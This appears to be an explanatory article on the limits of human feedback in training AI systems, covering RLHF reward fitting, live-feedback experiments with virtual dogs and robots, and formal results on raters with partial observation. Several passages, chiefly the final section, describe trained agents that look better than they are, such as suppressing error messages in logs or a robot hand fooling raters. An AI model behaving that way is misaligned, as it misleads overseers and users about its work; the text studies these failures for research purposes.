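# The limits of human evaluative feedback in training AI systems

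## How human judgments become a reward

Evaluative feedback is a human judgment of how good some behaviour was. Developers train AI systems on it by having people praise, score or compare what a system does, then making the behaviour they approved of more likely. Researchers first used the method to teach game-playing programs and simulated robots, and it later shaped the chat assistants now in wide public use. Its limits come from relying on the people who give the feedback, called raters. They see and understand only part of what a system does. Judging takes effort, and the same rater sometimes contradicts an earlier judgment. Different raters also want different things, so a single scale of good and bad cannot represent them all.

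The method belongs to reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its policy to collect more of it. A policy is the rule by which the system chooses what to do or say. In the textbook case, a designer specifies the reward in advance, as with the score in a video game. For many tasks, nobody knows how to do this. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. The designer would need to write the reward as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple formula often produces behaviour that scores well but that nobody wanted.

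### Praise, ratings and comparisons

Evaluative feedback has three common forms. In live praise or punishment, a trainer watches an agent act and sends a positive or negative signal within moments. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where the trainer approves when the character jumps over a skull and disapproves when it runs into one. One early method in the survey turned each signal into a reward of +0.5 or −0.5 and counted silence as zero. The trainer has to stay present throughout, and the trainer's reaction speed limits how fast the agent can learn.

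A rating is a score for a single output, such as a mark from 1 to 5 or a thumbs-up in a chat application. Ratings can express how much better one answer is than another, but only if the rater scores consistently, and many do not. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) observe in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters are often unsure how to quantify success, and that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing. Raters also use the same 0–100 scale in different ways, which *PEBS* (2026) tries to correct.

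In a comparison, the rater chooses the better of two outputs or stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues found that comparisons were easier for people in some domains and just as useful for learning what people wanted. The interface may offer more than two options. *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook by Lambert, describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. The developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced each answer to A or B before training on it.

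A comparison records which action a rater prefers but not how strongly, so training on comparisons can favour the kind of action with the lower average value. In a hypothetical example from Casper and colleagues, raters always value one kind of action at 1. They value another kind at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook it and score it 0 in the other 60%. The second kind averages 4 but loses most comparisons, so training favours the first.

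When a system learns from demonstrations instead, it imitates a person performing the task. This requires a skilled person, and some tasks cannot be demonstrated at all, such as controlling a robot that has many joints and does not resemble a human body. Judging a performance takes less skill. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) compares the rater to a sports coach who cannot play at the athlete's level but can still tell good play from bad. It also reports a case in which agents that learned from live feedback outperformed the people who had trained them. This is the strongest practical argument for evaluative feedback, but it holds only while people can recognise good behaviour that they could not produce.

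A program can compute some rewards without a human judge. It can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution or, in one of Lambert's examples, verify that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. A rater's choice can't be checked against such a standard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts mathematical datasets with comparisons, which are judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and on which two reasonable raters may disagree. Lambert adds that the chosen answer is often only the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong.

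### From comparisons to a trained policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to human judgments and then trains a policy to score well on it. The reward model, usually a neural network, gives each output a single score. It imitates the rater so that it can score all of the system's experience, which may run to thousands of hours, far more than any rater could score. In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, raters judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

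Developers begin by collecting comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gave contractors a task description of one or two sentences and showed them pairs of video clips lasting one to two seconds each. The contractors picked the better clip, or marked the pair as equal or impossible to compare. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and an experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. About an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, a behaviour for which the researchers had no obvious formula. With a chat assistant, raters compare two answers to the same prompt, after the assistant has learned to predict text and to imitate answers that people wrote.

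Next, developers fit the reward model, and for this they need a rule that links scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used since 1952. It makes the chance of choosing one output over another a logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of output A. If A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is one half. Suppose 100 raters compare A with B and 73 choose A. This result is most probable when the gap between the scores makes the formula give 0.73, so the fitted gap is r(A) − r(B) = ln(73/27), or about 1. Christiano and colleagues compare the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other.

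The formula uses only the differences between scores. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that adding 50 to every score changes no prediction, so a high score has no meaning apart from the scores of the alternatives. The gaps also have to add up. If B beats a third output C by the same 73 to 27, the gap between A and C must be about 2, and the formula predicts that 88 raters in 100 will choose A over C. But real choices can form a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, when a different quality decides each comparison. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists such cycles among the violations of the model, since no set of scores reproduces them.

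Bradley–Terry is the two-option case of the Boltzmann model, a general account of imperfect choice in which a person picks each option with a probability proportional to exp(β·r). Here r is the option's reward, and β measures how reliably the person finds the best option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and at very large β the person almost never errs. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that researchers usually set β to 1, and that estimating it requires some independent knowledge of the reward. For example, 73 votes in 100 fit a reward gap of 1 with β = 1 as well as they fit a gap of one half with β = 2.

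Jeon and colleagues (2020) justify the Boltzmann model in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They show that it describes a person who settles for options that are good enough on average, with no further assumption about how that person chooses. Whether raters resemble this person is an empirical question. In the plain formula, errors vanish as the gap grows, but people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate even on easy pairs. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted for this by assuming that the rater answers at random 10% of the time. On that assumption, the same 73 votes imply a gap of about 1.13 instead of 1, so the reward depends on a theory of human error as well as on the votes. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) warn that current methods perform much worse when the theory is wrong.

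Finally, developers train the policy. The system produces outputs, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. For language models, developers also subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the starting policy. Without the penalty, Casper and colleagues report, language models often drift into nonsensical text that the reward model scores highly.

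Liu and colleagues give the optimal policy under this arrangement. Each output's probability is its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/τ), where τ is the strength of the penalty, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting policy produces A and B equally often, the optimal policy with τ = 1 produces A 73% of the time, which matches the split among the raters. With τ = 0.1, it produces A more than 20,000 times as often as B, so a divided vote becomes nearly uniform output even when the formula is applied correctly.

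Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the comparisons. Liu and colleagues show that this method relies on the same Bradley–Terry link between rewards and choices, so the problems with that link also apply here.

### Four assumptions behind the fit

A split of 73 to 27 can come about in several ways. Each rater might lean towards A and pick it 73% of the time. Alternatively, 73 raters might always want A and 27 always want B. It is also possible that 46 raters firmly favour A while the other 54 have no idea and guess, with half of the guesses landing on A. Or the majority might have switched to B if the interface had shown them an error in A. The fitted gap is about 1 in every case. To read it as a measure of how much better A is, one has to assume four things about the rater:

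1. The rater sees what matters about the behaviour.
2. The rater can judge it.
3. The rater would give the same answer again, apart from random error.
4. The rater is interchangeable with other raters.

Human raters can misjudge a system when they see only part of what it did or caused, a condition called partial observability. In a case that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, and raters judged it from flat images. The hand learned to place itself between the viewer and the object, because from that angle this looked like a grasp to the raters. Raters can also misjudge an answer they have read in full, for example by rewarding its confident tone when the content is false.

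The assumption about repeated answers requires the rater to have a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and that training on it is defensible. But the Bradley–Terry fit treats a rater with no preference, or one whose answer follows the wording or the order of presentation, in the same way. They think the standard assumptions plausibly hold where one answer is clearly better, and they are concerned about contested matters such as harmfulness or political neutrality.

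When developers pool the data, they treat raters as interchangeable. The standard fit drops the record of who made which choice and, according to *PEBS*, produces the reward of an average rater who may match no actual rater. Liu and colleagues ask whether the fit should estimate an average, a separate reward for each group or person, or some compromise that is robust to disagreement. Statistics alone does not settle that. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, raise the more basic doubt that there may be no true reward to recover for matters of taste.

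The evidence is organised by which of these assumptions fails, because each failure needs a different kind of test. Researchers study missing information mathematically, and poor judgment with tasks whose right answers they already know. They detect inconsistency by showing a rater the same item twice, and measure disagreement by showing the same item to many raters.

### Which problems RLHF could fix

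Casper and colleagues surveyed these problems in 2023 and wrote that there had been "relatively little public work" setting out the flaws of RLHF systematically. They called a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could deal with it, and fundamental if fully solving it would require a method other than RLHF. Improvements to RLHF might still ease a fundamental problem. The table shows their verdicts next to the four assumptions.

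| Assumption | Problem in the survey | Verdict | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rater sees what matters | Partial observability | Tractable | Developers can show raters everything the policy observes |
| The rater can judge it | Difficulty of judging hard tasks | Fundamental | Human intelligence and cognitive capacity are limited |
| The rater can judge it | Systems can mislead raters | Fundamental | Nobody can fully remove human fallibility, least of all while training pushes against it |
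| The rater would answer the same again | Simple mistakes from lack of time, attention or care | Tractable, but marginal | Better working conditions and quality checks help |
| Raters are interchangeable | One reward for a diverse society | Fundamental | The limit applies to AI alignment in general |

These verdicts are expert judgments, each supported by a sentence or two of argument, and the survey describes the distinction as soft. Some of the verdicts are in tension. Better working conditions and more careful checking would reduce simple mistakes, but they cost money, and the survey classes the trade-off between cost and quality as fundamental. Unlike the rest, the verdict on diversity applies beyond human raters. If no single reward can represent people who want different things, replacing the raters with another source of scores doesn't solve the problem.

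The survey's verdict on partial observability is the most open to challenge. Showing raters everything the policy observes would have helped with the robot hand. But a system can cause effects it does not observe, and showing raters its observations would not reveal those effects. Casper and colleagues also concede that the full information may be hard to present in a form people can follow, and that raters with limited time and attention can miss part of what they are shown. Few raters would read the whole record of an agent that worked for hours. In that case, supplying the missing information replaces the problem of partial observability with the problem of judging difficult work, which the survey classes as fundamental. Later mathematical work on partial observability examines what training produces when the information stays missing.

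## Experiments in which people train agents with praise and punishment

Experiments on live feedback use simple tasks, such as training a virtual dog to walk to a house. The trainer sees the whole scene and knows what the agent should do, so few failures come from missing information or difficult judgments. The experiments test how people use praise and punishment, and whether learning algorithms interpret these signals as people intend them.

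### Praise for what the agent should do next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot to bake a cake. The robot had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, transfer the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. It learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-term reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Trainers sent rewards between −1 and +1 by dragging the mouse, and could click on an object to show that a reward was about it. The researchers told them that they could give the robot feedback but could not tell it what to do. Participants earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot could then bake alone. All but one succeeded in teaching it.

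Many participants gave instructions anyway. Of the 18 participants, 15 rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf, presumably because they wanted the robot to pick it up, since an empty bowl there is not an achievement at any stage of the recipe. The algorithm ignored which object they had clicked and credited the reward to what the robot had just done, so praise that meant "use the bowl" could reinforce putting down the eggs.

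Participants also praised more than they punished. On average, 69.8% of a person's rewards were positive, and most people gave mostly positive rewards even in the first quarter of training, before the robot behaved correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that trainers wanted to encourage the robot, or that they gave up on punishment because the robot did not visibly react to it. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012), in *How humans teach agents*, also found this tendency in two experiments in which students trained an agent to play Tetris.

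If an agent tries to collect as much praise as possible, this generosity can teach it the wrong behavior. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 39 people rate single moves by virtual dogs from −1 to +1. The dogs had to follow a path to a house and stay out of a garden. The researchers added up the feedback for a loop of six moves that followed the path and returned to its start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people. A dog that wanted the most praise would therefore walk in circles and never enter the house. Few participants can have assumed that dogs ignore future rewards, since 92% believed that a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all.

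In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) report the same tendency across three sets of experiments, some with agents that learned during the session. They conclude that people use praise to tell the learner that an action was right, and expect the learner to understand it that way.

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had already proposed an algorithm, TAMER, that avoids such loops. They reasoned that a person who praises a move has already considered where it leads, so the agent should not add up praise over time. TAMER fits a function H(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback for action a in situation s. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback, so praise further around the loop does not attract it. However, TAMER assumes that the feedback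 for an action in a given situation doesn't depend on how well the agent usually behaves, and it learns nothing when the trainer gives no feedback.

### What a trainer's silence means

Dog trainers often give treats for correct behaviour and withhold them otherwise, so a dog that gets no treat has probably done something wrong. When a trainer only scolds, silence means the dog has behaved correctly. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied how common these strategies are and how an algorithm could allow for them.

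In one experiment, participants taught a virtual dog to chase away rats. Every two seconds a rat appeared at one of 12 points around the screen, and the dog ran to one of the four edges. The trainer could reward the dog, punish it or do nothing, and ended the session when satisfied. The researchers classified each session by whether the trainer responded to more than half of the dog's correct actions, and to more than half of its wrong ones. They ran the experiment with volunteers and then with paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks. Some of the workers trained a robot, a snake or an arrow instead of a dog.

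| Strategy | Usual response to a correct action | Usual response to a wrong action | Volunteers (227 sessions) | Mechanical Turk (519 sessions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-focused | Reward | Silence | 125 (55%) | 59 (11%) |
| Balanced | Reward | Punishment | 93 (41%) | 446 (86%) |
| Punishment-focused | Silence | Punishment | 6 (3%) | 4 (1%) |
| Inactive | Silence | Silence | 3 (1%) | 10 (2%) |

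The two groups differ so much that neither column represents people in general. The researchers recruited some volunteers from online dog-training communities, and in the first volunteer study, people with more dog-training experience were more likely to be reward-focused. The Mechanical Turk workers earned a bonus if the agent reached 90% accuracy, which may have encouraged them to respond to everything. The researchers also excluded workers' sessions in which the agent learned less than half of the task. Replacing the dog with a robot made no significant difference, so the trainers' backgrounds and incentives probably mattered more than the agent's appearance.

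Loftin and colleagues built these strategies into an algorithm called SABL, for strategy-aware Bayesian learning. In their model, the trainer first judges whether an action was right, and makes a mistake with probability ε. The trainer then stays silent with probability μ+ after an action that seemed right and μ− after one that seemed wrong. The chance of silence is therefore:

P(silence, if the action was right) = (1 − ε)μ+ + εμ−

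P(silence, if the action was wrong) = εμ+ + (1 − ε)μ−

If a trainer misjudges 10% of actions, close to the 8.5% that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers, a reward-focused trainer might stay silent after 10% of the actions they judge right (μ+ = 0.1) and 90% of those they judge wrong (μ− = 0.9). Silence then follows a right action with probability 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, and a wrong one with probability 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. If the action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, silence makes it 82% likely to be wrong. For a punishment-focused trainer the two values of μ are swapped, and silence makes the action 82% likely to be right. For a balanced trainer μ+ equals μ−, so silence is equally likely after right and wrong actions and gives no information about which one occurred.

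Explicit praise doesn't have this ambiguity. A trainer rewards a right action with probability (1 − ε)(1 − μ+) and a wrong one with probability ε(1 − μ+). The factor (1 − μ+) cancels when the algorithm compares the two, so the trainer's strategy doesn't affect the result. If an action is equally likely to be right or wrong before the trainer praises it, and ε is 0.1, it is 90% likely to be right afterward.

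Trainers rarely say which strategy they are using, so Loftin and colleagues wrote a second version, I-SABL, that infers it. In situations where explicit feedback has already shown which action is right, the algorithm can check whether the trainer tends to be silent after right actions or wrong ones. In the second volunteer study, the dog learned the whole task in 50% of sessions with I-SABL, compared with 23% with a version of SABL that assumed a balanced trainer. That study had few participants, many of them experienced dog trainers, so it favoured an algorithm that could learn from silence.

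In simulations, a wrong assumption about what a trainer's silence means slowed learning or made it fail. With a simulated reward-focused trainer, I-SABL identified the desired behaviour after 69 steps on average. SABL needed 153 steps when it assumed a balanced trainer, and it failed in most runs when it assumed a punishment-focused one. Ignoring silence, as TAMER does, is therefore safer than assuming that one trainer means the same by it as another does.

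SABL still leaves out some differences between trainers. In the 2015 experiment by Ho and colleagues, 17 of the 39 people praised correct moves and punished wrong ones. Another 17 judged the dog by where it was, and praised it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. SABL would treat this praise as a mistake, although most of these people had mentioned the house when the researchers asked them about the task.

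Trainers also changed strategy during 15% of sessions in the first volunteer study, most often from reward-focused to balanced. One trainer reported tolerating mistakes while the dog was "new" to the task and punishing them later.

### The same step after good and bad behaviour

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people's feedback depends on the agent's current policy. They asked Mechanical Turk workers to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. A "bad" dog walked straight through the green squares, an "alright" dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a "good" dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, the trainer set a slider between −50 (severe punishment) and +50 (generous reward).

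Each trainer watched three rounds in which the researchers had fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two rounds, some trainers saw a bad dog, some an alright dog and some a good dog. In the third round, every dog took the alright route. The researchers compared the feedback that the three groups gave for the same first step in that round.

| Behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback for the same "alright" step | Median |
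|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and to punish it otherwise. If feedback depended only on the action, the three groups should have responded about the same. The group that had seen bad behaviour differed significantly from both other groups, which did not differ significantly from each other. Responses also varied widely within each group, with standard deviations above 20 points, and MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part. The experiment is therefore better evidence that feedback can change sign than of how large the change usually is.

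MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, and model it with the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the average of Q over the actions the policy would choose in that situation. The advantage is therefore positive when an action is better than the agent's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse.

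As a hypothetical example, suppose that a good action is worth 10, an alright one 5 and a bad one 0. The learner takes the good action with probability p and the bad one otherwise, so V = 10p. Its occasional good and alright actions then have these advantages:

| p | V | Advantage of the good action | Advantage of the alright action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +10 | +5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | +5 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | −5 |

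Trainers praise the good action less as the learner adopts it, and eventually stop, because there is less left to improve. A trainer who is used to bad behaviour praises the alright action, while one who is used to good behaviour punishes it, even though the action's value stays the same.

The researchers built an algorithm on this idea, called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans). It treats the trainer's feedback f as an estimate of the advantage and changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

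Δθ = α · f · ∇log π(s, a)

where π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses the action, α sets the size of the change, and the last term is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback strengthens the action, negative feedback weakens it, and zero changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, which no small change can improve. The trainer has to judge the agent's usual behaviour by watching it, and people can do this well on simple tasks. When Ho and colleagues had 37 people train one dog over eight short "days", their estimates of its ability had an average correlation of 0.93 with its programmed ability.

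An agent trained with TAMER can abandon a correct behaviour when praise for it fades, because TAMER treats each signal as a sample of a fixed quantity. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this with a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER to train it to stay still when it saw a ball, sending many rewards in quick succession, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When they presented both objects together, the robot correctly stayed still, and they gave it a single reward. It then moved forward, because the single reward was smaller than the earlier burst and lowered the predicted feedback for staying below the prediction for moving. Under COACH, any reward for staying would have strengthened that behaviour.

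The researchers designed this case to expose the flaw, and one of them was the trainer. Their grid-world simulations give a more balanced comparison. When the simulated feedback followed the advantage function, COACH learned best, and TAMER failed to improve in 29% of runs. When each action had a fixed score, TAMER did slightly better than COACH. The better algorithm for human trainers therefore depends on how closely their feedback follows the advantage function.

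People's feedback only partly matches the advantage. When a dog always behaves alright, an alright step has an advantage of zero, but the group that saw this gave the most negative feedback. Perhaps these trainers had already punished the same step twice and were annoyed that nothing had changed. In the eight-day experiment, trainers still rewarded correct steps on the sixth and seventh days, when the dog's behaviour was perfect and a correct step had an advantage of zero. People seem to compare the learner both with its own past behaviour and with a fixed idea of what it should do.

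### Does feedback fade because trainers tire?

Several research groups have seen trainers give less feedback as training goes on. This is expected if feedback follows the advantage function, but fatigue could also explain it, as MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge. The cause affects how an algorithm should interpret the decline, because less praise is a sign that the agent has learned only if the trainer is responding to its progress rather than getting tired.

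Fatigue cannot explain the results of the "alright" step experiment, since all three groups judged the step in the third round of a short session. But that experiment measured a change of sign, not a gradual decline. In the eight-day experiment, rewards for correct steps did get smaller from the third day to the eighth. The dog also improved over most of this period, so either fatigue or the dog's improvement could explain the decline. One of Loftin's participants described deliberately fading rewards, moving to random ones as the dog got better.

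Thomaz and colleagues found that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although they had expected feedback to decline. Simple fatigue would have reduced feedback, so it cannot have been the main influence here. Feedback that followed the advantage function would not have risen either, at least once the learner improved. In interviews, participants said that they gave more feedback after realising that it helped the robot learn. The result does not rule out policy dependence, because the researchers counted how often people gave rewards and not how large the rewards were, and because the robot may still have had much left to learn.

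The Tetris experiments by Knox and colleagues cast some doubt on the explanation that people give more feedback because they believe it works. The researchers told some participants that the agent was learning from their feedback, and others that they were only critiquing a recording. Both groups gave feedback about equally often, and a statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by more than four to one.

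In another Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues made some agents choose worse moves whenever their trainer's feedback became less frequent. If trainers respond to the agent's behaviour, this should prompt more feedback. Across all participants, it made no significant difference. Among 36 people selected mainly because their agents had learned to play reasonably well, trainers gave feedback more often to the misbehaving agents than to agents that always played their best. However, this difference (p < 0.1) fell short of the usual threshold for significance, and the researchers chose the subgroup after seeing the overall result. The misbehaving agents also learned to play less well, so more frequent feedback did not by itself lead to better play.

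There is therefore good evidence that policy dependence influences whether people praise or punish, but much weaker evidence that it explains why they respond less often. A direct test would keep the agent's ability constant through a long session, so that any decline in feedback had to come from the trainer. Text labelling comes close to such a test, because raters judge a series of items without watching a learner improve.

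### From virtual dogs to language models

Developers cannot use a cake-baking experiment with eighteen people to estimate what share of chat users prefer praise to punishment. The share of reward-focused sessions varied even within the study by Loftin and colleagues, from 55% in one group to 11% in the other. The tasks also had a correct answer that every trainer knew, unlike many requests to a language model. But the experiments show that people use feedback differently even when the task is clear and they can see all of the agent's behaviour. There is no obvious reason why harder tasks would remove these differences.

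How far policy dependence matters for language models depends on the form of the feedback. Suppose a rater judges two complete answers, a and b, to the same prompt s, and judges both by their advantage. The difference is

A(s, a) − A(s, b) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

because V(s) appears in both terms and cancels. Nothing follows a complete answer, so its Q doesn't depend on the policy either. A rater who has become used to better answers may think less of both, but still has the same reason to prefer one of them. This is an argument for comparisons that has nothing to do with how easy they are for raters, although it fails if the rater holds the two answers to different standards.

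Ratings lack this protection. If people score the answers of successive versions of a model from 1 to 5, they may give an answer 4 when it is better than most and 3 once most answers are as good. A developer who pools the scores then has the same problem as TAMER, because the score falls when the model improves, even though the answer is no worse. None of the dog experiments tested this, and the effect should be smaller where raters see a random mixture of outputs and cannot tell whether the model is improving.

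Silence is hard to interpret wherever feedback is optional, as with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A user who presses neither might be satisfied, dissatisfied or uninterested. I-SABL could infer what silence meant because it had many responses from the same person to a small set of recurring situations. A developer who discards the record of who gave which response can't group responses by person, and users of a chat assistant seldom repeat the same request often enough for this kind of inference.

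Policy dependence can also look like inconsistency. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) examines feedback that 50 people gave in real time to agents playing three games. Nearly identical stretches of play received very different scores at different moments, which the paper treats as strong evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. Some of the variation may be inconsistency, but a trainer who compares the agent with its recent behaviour would also score the same play differently after a good spell than after a bad one. To distinguish inconsistency from policy dependence, researchers need to show a person the same recorded behaviour twice, with no changing learner in between.

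## Mathematical results on raters who see only part of the behaviour

A rater who judges a software agent often sees only a log or a final report and has to guess the rest. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out what standard RLHF learns from such guesses. They proved that when training settles on the wrong policy, that policy either looks better than it is, or gives up real value to avoid looking worse than it is, or both. The proof assumes idealised raters, so it doesn't show how often people are misled in practice.

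### What the rater sees and believes

In the model, a task is a sequence s of states. A state includes everything relevant, such as which programs are installed and which errors have occurred. Each state has a reward, and the rewards add up to the sequence's return, G(s). The value of a policy π, written J(π), is the average return of the sequences it produces. Developers want to maximise J.

The rater sees each state only through an observation function, O, which turns it into an observation such as a line in a log. Several states can produce the same line. From the observations, o, the rater forms a belief, B(s | o), which gives a probability to each sequence of states, s, that might have produced them. Lang and colleagues allow any belief whose probabilities sum to one, so the rater may reason well or badly.

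The rater then values a sequence at the return they expect, given what they saw:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over all sequences s′

The rater's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these expected returns as the scores. Standard RLHF assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the choices as judgments of what really happened. With unlimited comparisons, it recovers G_obs up to a constant and trains the policy to maximise the average of G_obs, J_obs(π), which measures how good the behaviour looks, rather than J, which measures how good it is. Lang and colleagues show that direct preference optimisation has the same problem, because it fits the same choices.

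As an illustration, suppose an agent has tried to install a program and failed. If the error stays in the log, the outcome is worth −1. If the agent suppresses the error message, the outcome is worth −5, because the user doesn't know that the program is missing. Skipping the installation would have been worth 0, and would also have left the log empty. A rater who sees an empty log and suspects a hidden failure with probability p values it at

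p × (−5) + (1 − p) × 0 = −5p

The rater values the visible error correctly, at −1. Training therefore favours hiding the error when −5p is greater than −1, that is, when p is below 0.2. If the rater thinks that one empty log in ten conceals a failure, p is 0.1, so training still favours hiding the error.

The problem arises because the rater's belief stays the same whatever the agent does. If the rater knew the exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, J_obs would equal J. If an agent hid every failure and never skipped a step, this rater would value an empty log at −5. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic because the rater could then calculate the policy's value without observing the agent.

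### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

The rater can be wrong about a sequence in two directions. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which the sequence looks better than it is, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which it looks worse:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

Averaging these over the sequences a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues use the averages to define two failures, each relative to a reference policy:

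- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy has a higher Ē⁺ than the reference policy, and a higher J_obs. The rater overestimates it more, and it looks better.
- **Overjustification:** the policy has a lower Ē⁻ than the reference policy, and a lower J. The rater underestimates it less, but it is worse.

Neither definition refers to intentions. A policy can meet the definition of deceptive inflation without representing the rater at all, as long as training has selected it for how its behaviour looks to the rater. Overjustification leaves the rater better informed, but it takes effort away from the task. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

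The central result, Theorem 4.5, assumes that observations are deterministic, so a given state always looks the same. If a policy π_obs maximises J_obs but is not truly optimal, it must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to any truly optimal policy π* that does not maximise J_obs.

The proof is short. For any sequence, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, because only one of the two errors can be above zero. Averaging over a policy's sequences gives Ē⁺ − Ē⁻ = J_obs − J. Subtracting this equation for π* from the one for π_obs, and rearranging, gives:

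[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] = [J_obs(π_obs) − J_obs(π*)] + [J(π*) − J(π_obs)]

Both terms on the right are positive, because π_obs looks better to the raters and π* is actually better. At least one term on the left must therefore be positive. If the first is positive, overestimation has risen, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, underestimation has fallen, which is overjustification.

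The failed installation shows both. With p = 0.1, the rater values a hidden failure at −0.5 when it is worth −5, an overestimate of 4.5. Compared with a visible failure, hiding it gains the agent 0.5 in the rater's estimate and loses the user 4, which together make up the 4.5. Now suppose that p = 0.3 and the installation cannot succeed, so the agent should skip it. Skipping is worth 0, but the rater values it at −1.5 and a visible failure at −1. Training then favours an attempt that is bound to fail, because the error message proves that the agent hid nothing. Compared with skipping, the attempt reduces the rater's underestimate by 1.5, which equals a gain of 0.5 in the rater's estimate plus a real loss of 1.

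The theorem compares policies, and does not imply that a rater who overestimates an agent has trained a bad one. Lang and colleagues construct cases where RLHF finds the best policy even though raters overestimate it, and others where it finds a poor policy that raters underestimate. An audit that found raters overestimating a system would therefore not by itself show that their feedback had selected the wrong behaviour.

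### Two software installations

Lang and colleagues apply the theorem to two small tasks in which the rater sees only a log. In the first, the agent installs graphics drivers, which earns a reward of 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics chips. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages during the CUDA installation, in which case failure subtracts a further r because the rater dislikes hidden errors. If the log shows the drivers but doesn't mention CUDA, the agent either stopped after the drivers or hid a failure. The rater assigns probability p to a hidden failure.

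Suppressing errors looks better than logging them whenever p is below 5/(5 + r). With r = 1 this threshold is 5/6, so a rater can still reward hiding errors even if they think a hidden failure is more likely than not. The table gives the true and apparent values for two of the paper's settings, both with r = 1.

| After installing the drivers | True value, 50% chance of success | Apparent value, p = 0.5 | True value, 10% chance of success | Apparent value, p = 0.9 |
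|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | **1** | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | **3.5** | 3.5 | −2.5 | **−2.5** |
| Try CUDA, suppress errors | 3 | **4.5** | −3.4 | −2.9 |

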